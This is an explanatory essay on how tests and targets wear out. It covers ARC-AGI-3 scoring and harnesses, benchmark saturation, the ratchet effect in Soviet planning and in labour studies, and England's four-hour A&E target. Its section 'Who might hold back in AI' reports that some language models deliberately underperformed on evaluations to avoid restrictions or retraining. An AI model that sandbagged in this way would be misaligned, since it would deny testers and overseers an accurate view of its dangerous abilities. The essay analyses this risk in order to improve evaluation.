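Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose an AI completes only the first three levels of a five-level game and takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each. It gets 25% for each of these levels and 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10%, for the game. If it later matches the baseline on the same three levels, its score rises to 40%, so more efficient play alone can quadruple the score.

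The foundation squares the ratio, so a model gets little credit for trying moves at random. It also ends a run once the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level, to limit costs that can reach tens of thousands of dollars.

The human baseline is well above the typical player's performance, though it is less demanding than one might expect from the claim that people can solve every game. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted it if at least two completed every level. The baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed a level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

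The foundation changed the test's human baseline almost immediately. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten players. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, with 0.37%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. By the paper's April edition, the baseline was the median player, which is more lenient. Opus 4.6 now led with 0.50%, Gemini had 0.40%, and GPT-5.4 had fallen to 0.20%. A more lenient baseline should not lower any score, so the foundation had probably changed something else or run the models again. The new order matters little, since 0.50% of 55 games is about a quarter of one game.

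### From under 1% to 62.7% in six months

Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was quick but at first expensive. NVIDIA's NVARC team won the 2025 competition with 24%, using a small model and synthetic training tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. The company Poetiq reached 54% at $30 per task by having Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions repeatedly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026. The model also scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

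ARC-AGI-3 at first looked much harder than the two earlier versions. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both of those but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same kind of test software and 99.9% with different software.

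### Why one model has two scores

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. It sends the model each new screen, passes the model's move back to the test, and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model can still see, which matters in a game that takes hundreds of moves.

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI ran the model with two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

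The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But OpenAI's figure is for the easier public games, while Opus 5's is for the semi-private ones. The gain from 13.3% to 38.3% is informative because both runs used the same games.

In response to OpenAI's findings, Chollet said that general settings available to every customer were acceptable, but a harness made for the benchmark was not. The difference matters because a specialised harness can contain much of the solution. With one built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

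By September, the foundation was using two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and keeps only the notes a model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the scores side by side, with each run's average cost per game across the 55 games.

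| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost per game, Standard | Cost per game, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |

Astra's lowest score with the Provider Adapter is 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness, and more reasoning makes little difference with the adapter. Astra therefore did worse with the Standard harness mostly because the harness discarded its earlier thinking. With that harness, it also scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort, perhaps because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

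The Standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to pass the test this way. The Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use a model, and arguably to how people took the test, since they could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. The foundation now reports both scores, but they cannot be compared with each other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

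### A gap that closed, or a training target

Each version of ARC-AGI may have exposed something that AI systems really could not do, and developers then built systems that could. Alternatively, each version may have become a target, and developers trained their models for its format without making them much better at learning new things.

The best case for a real gap comes from ARC-AGI-1. From 2019 to 2024, language models grew much larger and improved on most other tests, but still did badly on this one. Scores rose only when models began to reason before answering, and as of March 2026, new models that didn't do this still performed poorly. The foundation argues that the test detected an important change in AI that later made coding agents commercially successful.

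The foundation found evidence of training on the format when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. It gave the model grids of numbers without naming the benchmark or saying which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as the benchmark does. Gemini had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data. The test doesn't show how much that data raised its score, and developers were free to train on the public tasks.

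GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A model would do badly on the new games if they required an ability it lacked, but also if it had only practised grid puzzles, so the drop doesn't settle which explanation is right. The harness also accounts for part of the drop.

A better test is whether gains carry over to tasks developers had no reason to prepare for. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 results with its results on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically level with Anthropic's own Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules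 in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre. But Witness is one person's benchmark, and no one can tell from it what data Anthropic used. The foundation attributes Opus 5's lead to better reasoning and points out that the model solved five games no model had solved before.

The move Opus 5 didn't need to make also shows a weakness in counting actions. Solving an unfamiliar game in few moves suggests fast learning, but a player who knows the genre can skip much of the exploration. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure for longer. Astra may have done better because it learned faster than people, had more practice, or both.

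Cost per task has the same ambiguity. A high cost, as in Poetiq's $30 runs, suggests that a system searches through many possible answers. A low cost can mean that the model understands the task or that it was trained extensively on similar ones. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, much more than the foundation paid its human testers, who received about $13 per game attempted plus a $5 bonus for each one completed.

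Testing Astra on new private games with the same kinds of mechanics would show whether the old games had leaked, but not whether Astra had practised on other games of this kind. To rule that out, testers would also have to change features that Astra could have learned from practice, for example by renumbering the colours, changing the controls or using mechanics from outside the genre. People should adapt to these changes quickly, so a model that learns as they do should too.

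The evidence so far favours a mixture of explanations. Astra probably did not get its near-perfect score by memorising solutions, because the hidden games differ from the public ones. But the results on Witness suggest that some of Opus 5's earlier jump was specific to the genre. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of the real world. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves.

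### Measuring saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied whether other benchmarks wear out in the same way, and which features delay it. They selected 60 text-based benchmarks and compared the top five models on each. Their *saturation index* depends on how large the gap between the first and fifth models is compared with the uncertainty in their scores:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

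Here s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n, the number of test items, instead of the usual n, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results.

Suppose a test has 400 items, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 86%. The standard error is then 0.103, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation, and 0.9 or more very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

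These categories depend heavily on the choice of formula. Dividing by n in the same example gives an index of 0.05, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, though the overall ranking remained similar. Comparisons of saturation between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

The index also doesn't distinguish a test that is too easy from one that is too hard, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. The four scores in the April edition of *ARC-AGI-3* give an index of about 0.98, or very high saturation, even though the best model had scored 0.50%. This is only a rough illustration, since there were four models instead of five and the scores are not simple percentages of correct answers. Akhtar and colleagues recognise the problem and use *stagnation* for top models that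 score alike without being near the test's actual ceiling.

#### Age, size and secrecy

When all the features were analyzed together, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, while those with larger test sets tended to be less so. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant when age was analyzed alone.

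The effect of benchmark size is partly built into the index. With 10,000 items instead of 400, the same scores of 90% and 86% give an index of 0.47 instead of 0.86. More items make small differences easier to detect, but they don't stop models from reaching the ceiling.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets. These were about as saturated as the public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy alone. But a moderate benefit could easily go undetected in such a small group, so the result leaves open whether secrecy helps. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are more informative, because the foundation thinks that models came to fit their format even though the scored tasks were hidden.

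Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as one that was still unsaturated. Models have since passed 90% on both of its grid versions. The study also recommends that designers state in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. Such a rule would make it harder for a developer to call for a new test only when its own models stop improving on the old one.

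### What a solved test can still measure

Replacing a saturated test is not always the best response. CORE-Bench Hard measures whether AI agents can reproduce computational results from scientific code. In 2026, after agents' accuracy had reached the ceiling, researchers kept the benchmark and used it to study other things, including cost, reliability and how much of the performance came from the model rather than the software around it.

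The researchers first had to repair the benchmark because capable agents found shortcuts that were hard to foresee when agents were weaker. They released a corrected version, 1.1, and a separate set of unfamiliar tasks. On version 1.1, agents with similar accuracy still differed in other ways that matter to users.

The researchers also ran a small randomised experiment on real reproduction tasks, in which some people worked with an AI agent and others alone. The agent made people about twice as fast. This is probably an underestimate, because a fifth of the attempts without AI reached the time limit before they were complete. An accuracy score could not have shown this speedup, which is closer to what a research group wants from an agent.

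ARC-AGI-3 can serve a similar purpose. Astra's six Provider Adapter runs scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, but cost between $315 and $426 per game. A later model could match Astra's score for much less money.

This approach doesn't help measure how much harder a task a model could manage. METR faced that problem with its suite of software tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails, but the suite had only five tasks of 16 hours or more. One extra success or failure among those five changes the pass rate by 20 percentage points, and if a model passes nearly all of them, its time horizon is too long for METR to measure.

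Models were still improving at that point. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that METR struggled to measure, to 62.7% with Astra. To measure such models, METR needs a supply of longer tasks, but these are slow to produce. Someone has to write each task, check that the scoring is fair and find out how long a skilled person takes to complete it, which is now days for the most useful tasks.

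## Production quotas raised after success

The designers of ARC-AGI made their test harder whenever models solved it, which gave developers no reason to do badly on the current version. Soviet planners also raised targets after success, but they raised them for the same factories that had just succeeded, so managers could anticipate the next increase and had a reason to hold back.

The state gave each Soviet enterprise an output plan and paid its managers a bonus for meeting it. To set the plan, officials had to estimate what the enterprise could produce, but a firm generally knows more about its own capacity than the central planner does, according to *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983). Past output was therefore the obvious evidence to use. According to Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, when a factory met or exceeded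 its target, the planners raised the target for later years, which weakened the manager's reason to produce more now. The economist Joseph Berliner was already writing about the problem in 1954.

A manager in this position can protect next year's bonus in several ways. The manager can understate the factory's capacity while officials are drawing up the plan, or exceed the plan by only one or two percent, which earns the bonus without inviting a large increase. If the factory has met its plan by early December, the manager can also keep finished goods in the warehouse until January, when they count towards the new plan instead of raising it.

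The factory holds back production even if its output figures are accurate, so refitting the proxy would not help. Hidden capacity also does not appear in production statistics, so the best measurements of the ratchet effect come from other settings.

### What an extra unit of output is worth

In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) calls the use of current performance in setting future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. He models an enterprise that weighs a higher reward today against more ambitious targets later. A simple version of the problem shows how much of the incentive survives. Suppose that the manager gains b for each unit above the target and loses b for each unit below it, and that the planner adds a fraction λ of any overfulfilment to the next target:

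bonus = b × (output − target)

next target = target + λ × (output − target)

If the factory produces one extra unit this year and then returns to its usual output, the manager earns a bonus of b now, but next year's target is λ higher than it would have been. That reduces next year's overfulfilment by λ, so the target after that is only λ(1 − λ) higher, the following one λ(1 − λ)² higher, and so on. With λ = 0.5, the increases are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, ..., which add up to 1. The manager eventually loses b in later bonuses and gains only from having received the money earlier.

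If r is the yearly discount rate, the later losses are worth this much today:

bλ/(1 + r) + bλ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + … = bλ/(r + λ)

Subtracting them from b leaves b × r/(r + λ). With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, an extra unit is worth one sixth of b.

The same limit applies to a lasting improvement. Its yearly bonus shrinks from b to b/2 and then b/4, while the extra work continues. The improvement is worthwhile only if its yearly cost per unit is below b × r/(r + λ).

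| Share of overfulfilment added to the next target (λ) | Value of an extra unit, r = 0.1 | Value of an extra unit, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of b | 100% of b |
| 0.1 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 50% |
| 1 | 9% | 33% |

The first small amount of ratcheting causes most of the loss in the value of an extra unit. At a discount rate of 10%, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 halves that value, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduces it by only 8% of b.

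Managers who may soon change jobs have less reason to fear a higher target, because their successors would inherit it. A one-in-four chance of leaving each year raises the effective discount rate from 10% to about 47%. With λ = 0.5, an extra unit is then worth 48% of b to the manager instead of 17%.

### Sales goals in Chile

Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, studied the sales staff of CCU, the largest drinks company in Chile. About 65% of a salesperson's pay depended on performance, and most of that on sales relative to a monthly goal. Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of the sales units set these goals at their own discretion, and some raised them much more than others after good months. CCU then moved those units to a public formula:

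goal = 0.25 × last month's sales + 0.15 × sales two months ago + 0.10 × sales three months ago + 0.50 × sales in the same month last year

The formula is a ratchet whose weights add up to 1, so each extra case of beer raises later goals by a total of one case, as in the simple model. If the commission rose linearly, an extra case would be worth only about 5% of its commission at a discount rate of 10% a year.

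Some supervisors had ratcheted more strongly than the formula and others less, so the change reduced ratcheting for some salespeople and increased it for others. By comparing how their sales changed, Bojilov and colleagues estimate that reducing a supervisor's ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by an average of 19%. Going from no ratcheting to some lowered sales twice as much as going from average to high levels, which fits the pattern in the table. Ending ratcheting completely would raise sales by an estimated 34–39%. They treat this as an upper bound because CCU would have to promise never to use past sales when setting goals.

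In daily records from 2017 to 2019, salespeople slowed down as they neared their monthly goals. They sold 12% less per day at 90–100% of the goal, and 27% less above 120%, than on days when they had reached less than 80%. The commission stopped rising at 125% of the goal, which could explain part of the slowdown above 120%. It explains less of the slowdown at 90–100%, where further sales still earned more. One salesperson said "I just meet the goals" in a 2017 union report.

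Bojilov and colleagues review field experiments in which an employer told tree planters that it would revise their piece rate after seeing their first few days of work. The planters reduced their effort by around 20%.

Store managers behave similarly over a whole year. Bouwens and Kroos, in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction* (2011), found that managers with strong sales in the first three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth. Those who slowed down were more likely than the others to beat the next year's target.

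But raising targets after success does not always make people hold back. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) uses annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019. Companies raised targets after good performance, yet managers tended to find the next target easier, so the paper rejects the ratchet effect for this group. The result was stronger where managers knew more than their superiors about future performance and where long-term commitments were more credible. The companies may have raised targets by less than performance had improved, so successful managers kept part of the gain. However, perceived difficulty is a manager's own judgement and does not show how much more the manager could have achieved.

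### Schools that keep their pupils longer

From the 1996–97 school year, North Carolina paid a bonus to a school's principal and all its teachers if their pupils' test scores grew enough. The target for each grade depended on the same pupils' earlier scores, so a very good year in grade five made the grade-six target harder to reach. Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, noticed that this matters only to a school that still has the pupils in grade six. It therefore affects K-8 schools, which teach kindergarten to grade eight, but not K-5 schools, whose pupils leave after grade five.

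If schools were holding back, grade-five scores should have risen more at K-5 schools than at K-8 schools. The gap should be smaller in grade four, when both types of school still had future targets to protect. The table shows how many points scores rose on the state's test scale after the reform, adjusted for differences between pupils, teachers and locations.

| Grade | Gain at K-5 schools | Gain at K-8 schools | Difference |
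|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 7.52 | 7.05 | 0.47 |
| Five | 8.77 | 7.31 | 1.46 |

The gap grew by 0.99 points between grades four and five, or 5.9% of a standard deviation in grade-five scores. Estimates with fewer adjustments are 4.7% and 5.5%. For comparison, earlier research attributes 8–15% of a standard deviation to teachers. Subtracting the grade-four gap removes any rural trend that affected both grades equally, which matters because most K-8 schools are rural.

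The comparison with K-8 schools became stronger when Macartney limited it to schools that had kept the same range of grades. A similar comparison with K-6 schools lost its statistical significance, though that sample had only 36 K-6 schools. Teachers who had stayed in the same grade accounted for about half of the K-8 effect, which suggests much of it came from reduced effort. Principals also seem to have moved stronger teachers to higher grades, where a good result raised fewer future targets.

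Scores rose at every type of school after the reform, so the ratchet effect probably reduced the scheme's benefit without cancelling it.

### When workers can leave

The same problem arose under piece rates at an American tyre factory described in 1931. When workers raised their earnings to $12 a day, management immediately cut the rate. The workers then believed that $7 was the most they could earn, and took care not to produce more. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes this case and reports an experiment that isolates the choice those workers faced.

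The experiment had 159 participants in nine sessions. Some played owners of a food stand, others played capable workers who rented it, and a computer played less capable workers. In the first stage the rent was low, and each worker chose high or low output. The owner saw the output but not whether the worker was capable, then chose a low or high rent for a second stage that lasted twice as long.

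In the first stage, a capable worker earned 35 points from high output and 22.5 from low output. But high output revealed the worker's ability. If the owner then set a high rent, the worker earned 34 in the second stage, for a total of 69. A worker who hid this ability through low output and got the low rent could earn 70 in the second stage, for a total of 92.5.

In the one-stage game, capable workers without competition chose low output about 4% of the time. The table shows what happened in the first stage of the longer game and how owners set the rent afterwards.

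| Market | Capable workers choosing low output | High rent after high output | High rent after low output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner per worker | 61% | 92% | 12% |
| Two owners per worker | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| Two workers per owner | 12% | 94% | 46% |

With two owners per worker, a capable worker could move to the other stand if the first owner raised the rent. In 97% of cases, workers who had revealed their ability still received at least one offer at the low rent. With two workers per owner, hiding ability also gained workers little, because the owner might hire someone else in the second stage and often charged the high rent even after low output.

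The result without competition comes from only 14 capable workers, four of whom always chose high output. But the difference between markets with and without competition is large, and it helps explain why the ratchet effect was so strong in Chile, where CCU's sales staff had few comparable employers. A Soviet enterprise had even less choice, since it could not work for a different planner.

### Remedies and their costs

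If a planner resets the target to last year's output every year (λ = 1), a lasting improvement earns a bonus for only one year. If the planner instead promises to leave the target unchanged for, say, five years, an improvement in the first year earns a bonus in all five. An improvement in the fifth year still earns only one year's bonus, so the manager has a reason to postpone it until the next period begins.

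If the promise is kept, a target that turns out to be too easy or impossible stays in force until the period ends. The promise is also hard to make credible. Laffont and Tirole (1988) observe that contracts are costly to write and that people cannot foresee every circumstance, so organisations leave some decisions to someone's discretion. That person can then use what the other side's performance has revealed.

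Comparing people with their peers weakens the link between a person's own success and their next target. IESE Business School describes a five-year study of 376 branches of a travel company. The branches sold the same products and worked in similar ways, so managers could use other branches' results to judge whether a change in sales was likely to last. If a branch's target follows the average output of 20 branches, including its own, an extra unit from that branch raises the target by only a twentieth as much as it would if the target followed that branch alone. With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the extra unit is then worth 96% of b.

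Targets based on peers' performance require comparable peers, and a country's only turbine producer has none. Peers can also agree to hold back together. In a laboratory study that Bojilov and colleagues cite, people whose output was measured as a group held back only when they could communicate. A branch may also improve and still miss its target because the others improved more. Health insurers face this risk under the peer-based cut-offs in Medicare's star ratings.

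The planner can avoid guessing an enterprise's capacity by offering its manager a menu of targets that pays the most for an honest forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that a manager earns 2 roubles for each unit forecast, plus 1 for each unit produced above the forecast, minus 3 for each unit below it. A manager who can produce 100 units earns 200 roubles by forecasting 100, but only 190 by forecasting 90 (180 + 10) or 110 (220 − 30). When output is uncertain, the best forecast under these rates is the level the enterprise has an even chance of exceeding.

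The Soviet Union later adopted a bonus scheme that rewarded accurate forecasts. It reduced the ratchet effect but could not eliminate it, because planners could still use an honest forecast this year to decide what to demand next year. Under a menu, planners also pay larger bonuses to enterprises that are already more capable. In this example, a factory with a capacity of 100 earns 20 roubles more than one with a capacity of 90, even if neither has to work harder to reach its limit.

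The planner can also weaken the ratchet. In Macartney's model, part of what pupils gain in grade five carries over to their grade-six scores. If the grade-six target rises by exactly that amount, a good year neither helps nor hurts the school later, so the school has no reason to hold back. But a target set this way is easier to meet, which can reduce the incentive to teach well in the current year.

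### Who might hold back in AI

In the formula for the ratchet effect, an extra unit of output has its full value when the discount rate is very large, as it is for someone who cares only about the present. Training a model only on its current reward is similar, so the adaptive curriculum AdaRFT creates no direct ratchet effect.

The model's developer has a stake in the next threshold. It usually knows more about the model than outside testers do, and it deals with the same testers and regulators for each release. Charness and colleagues list private information, a repeated relationship, and the absence of binding long-term agreements among the conditions for a ratchet effect.

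Whether a developer benefits from holding back depends on the test. A high coding score attracts customers who could otherwise choose a rival, so competition encourages developers to show what their models can do, as it did with workers in the experiment. But a high score for dangerous abilities may trigger expensive safeguards under limits the developer set for itself, so competition gives it a reason to prefer a low score. It could get one without falsifying anything, for example by giving the model less time or poorer tools. Such choices can change scores a lot, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses shows.

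A model that knows how people will use its score might also hold back, even if its developer wants an accurate result. In experiments, some language models have deliberately done worse on tests when information available to them suggested that a high score would lead to restrictions or retraining.

The remedies from planning are hard to apply to AI testing. A tester cannot promise to ignore a dangerous result, because the purpose of the test is to act on it. Comparing models does not help if the same incentive lowers all their scores. Menus of targets reward honest forecasts with bonuses, but a developer would need a very large bonus to offset the cost of delaying a product. Testers therefore need enough access to look for hidden abilities themselves, including the freedom to choose the tools and the number of attempts.

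## England's four-hour emergency target: a threshold lowered when it was missed

Soviet planners raised the targets of factories that met them, whereas England's National Health Service (NHS) has lowered its best-known target, which covers accident and emergency (A&E) departments. The official standard, given in NHS England's *Statistical commentary July 2026* (2026), is that 95% of patients should be admitted, transferred or discharged within four hours of arrival.

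This rule combines two thresholds, a four-hour limit for each patient and a requirement that hospitals meet that limit for 95% of patients. Successive revisions have changed the percentage but not the time limit.

### From 98% to 78%

The government announced the policy in 2000, and it took effect in all English public hospitals in 2004. According to Gruber, Hoe and Stoye's *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2019), the target was set at 98% in December 2004 and cut to 95% in November 2010. HSJ's *A&Es miss national objective with record low performance* reports that hospitals missed a later interim target of 90%. After the pandemic, recovery targets started at 76%, and according to the health think tank The King's Fund, NHS England then asked for 78% by March 2026.

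| Period | Required share | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Rising each year | 77% |
| April–June 2004 | Not yet 98% | 94.7% |
| 2004–05 | 98% from December 2004 | 96% |
| 2011–13 | 95% | Close to 95% |
| March 2026 | 78% (official standard 95%) | 77.1% |

The March 2026 result comes from the *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026), published by NHS Providers, the association of NHS hospitals and other services. It was the best since July 2021 but still missed the reduced target and was about the same as in 2002. The comparison with 2002 is rough because demand and the mix of departments have changed. In April the share was 76.9% (NHS Providers, 2026).

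The national share also combines very different results, because it includes walk-in centres and minor injury units, which see simpler cases. In January 2026, NHS Providers (2026) put the overall share at 72.5%, but experimental data for the larger and specialist departments gave only 58.1%. If the minor units dealt with 98% of their patients within four hours, these figures imply that those units saw roughly 36% of all patients. With that mix, the NHS could reach 78% overall while a third of patients at the other departments waited more than four hours. It could also raise the overall share by treating more minor cases, even if waits at major hospitals got no shorter.

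### How hospitals met the deadline

Hospital managers had strong reasons to meet the target. Those who repeatedly missed it risked losing their jobs, and from 2001 the government published ratings of every hospital trust (an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals). Hospitals later faced fines too. In 2011–12, one that missed the 95% target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who had stayed more than four hours, according to Gruber and colleagues, who convert all sums to dollars. Hospitals received an average of $140 for treating an A&E patient.

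Together, the two thresholds meant that one more late patient could cost a department thousands of dollars. Suppose a department sees 2,000 patients in a week. If 100 of them stay too long, it scores exactly 95% and pays nothing. With one more late patient, it misses the target and pays for all 101, a total of $30,300.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the early system "targets and terror", compare it with Soviet planning, and describe how hospitals gamed it. Departures from A&E peaked at the four-hour mark. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that hospitals commonly brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed help for other seriously ill people who needed those ambulances.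 For a separate 12-hour limit on waiting for a bed, hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

Some of these responses are worse for patients than others. Extra doctors do shorten waits, but only while they are there. Keeping patients in an ambulance queue starts the clock later without shortening their wait.

In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients left A&E within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said that they had. Some of this 19-point gap may come from patients misremembering times rather than from gaming. In a similar survey in 2002–03, the figure was 69%, which suggests that waits did fall, though by less than the official figures showed. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, also found that every trust had reduced patients' time in A&E since 2002.

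Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data, much of which came from the hospitals that the government was rating. Bevan and Hood suspected that ministers had little wish to look for problems that would cast doubt on a success.

### Using the spike to estimate the effect

It is hard to tell whether the target helped patients. It applied to the whole of England at once, so there were no unaffected hospitals to compare against, and nobody had collected systematic data on waiting times before it began. Gruber and colleagues used the spike at four hours instead. Their method, called *bunching*, comes from tax research, where economists study how reported incomes cluster around the points where tax rates change.

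The study covered 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The researchers grouped the visits by length into ten-minute intervals, set aside those between 180 and 400 minutes, and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. The curve across the gap is their estimate of how many visits would have ended at each time without the target. Many more patients left just before four hours than the curve predicted, and fewer left afterwards. The researchers chose 400 minutes as the upper limit because the surplus before four hours then equalled the shortfall after it, as it should if the target moved departures from after four hours to before.

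The target's effects on treatment are harder to estimate. Admissions also spike at four hours, but this could happen even if the target changed no medical decisions. This is because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, and hurrying patients out before the deadline changes which ones leave at that time.

In an invented example, hospitals without the target admit 30% of patients who leave between three and four hours and 50% of those who stay longer. With the target, one in five patients in the three-to-four-hour group would otherwise have stayed longer. The expected admission rate for that group is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50%, or 34%. If the actual rate is 39%, the target caused the extra five points by changing doctors' decisions. Gruber and colleagues made the same calculation for tests, costs and deaths.

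The calculation only works if the hurried patients are typical of those who would have stayed beyond four hours. If doctors had hurried only the healthiest, their better health could explain why fewer of them died. The researchers tested this using characteristics that the target cannot change. After the adjustment, they found no significant difference in age, arrival by ambulance or the risk of death predicted from patients' characteristics. The hurried patients did have slightly worse medical histories, which would make the target look less beneficial than it was.

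### Shorter waits, extra admissions and fewer deaths

The target shortened the average visit by seven minutes. It shortened visits lasting between 180 and 400 minutes by an average of 21 minutes, and patients whose visits it brought under four hours left 59 minutes sooner.

The target also distorted treatment. The chance of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, about 12% above the expected level. The extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or days spent in hospital, so many patients were probably admitted mainly to meet the four-hour limit. Doctors ordered slightly more tests in A&E but gave no more treatment there. Total costs over 30 days rose by about 5%, almost entirely because of higher payments for inpatient care.

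Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. After a year the reduction was about 3%. If the benefit lasted only a year and led to no later costs, each year of life saved cost about $43,000, just above the $28,000 to $42,000 that Gruber and colleagues give as the British benchmark for good value.

The target could save lives and still be gamed because hospitals responded to it in more than one way. Diagnosing patients earlier can help them, while admitting them only on paper does them little good. To find out which response reduced deaths, Gruber and colleagues compared 36 groups of diagnoses. The target cut waits and deaths most in the more serious groups, but it did not increase admissions more in those groups. They also compared days when the wards were crowded with days when they were not. The target caused fewer extra admissions on crowded days, because there were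 fewer beds, but it reduced deaths by about as much. Both comparisons suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, reduced deaths.

The researchers accept in a VoxEU column that these group comparisons "are not causal". A later study of more than five million patients in England is at least consistent with them. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk* reports that the study found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours after arrival. Patients who wait that long may also differ from others in ways the study missed.

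A 14% fall in deaths is surprisingly large for a saving of 21 minutes, so the method's weak points matter. Hospitals might have entered false times, but a check for overly common final digits suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of the records. More seriously, the researchers found that hospitals sped up care for some patients by neglecting others. When many patients were close to four hours, new arrivals who were likely to need more than three hours waited longer. New arrivals with simpler problems did not, which is consistent with the method's assumption that the target doesn't affect them.

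The estimate also covers only the short-term effect of the deadline. It leaves out the effect of the staff and computer systems that hospitals had added since the target began, so it doesn't measure the policy's full benefit or cost. The data come from years when hospitals met the four-hour limit for close to 95% of patients, so the results may not hold for the crowded departments of 2026, where many patients wait longer than four hours whatever the staff do.

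### Fourteen trusts without the target

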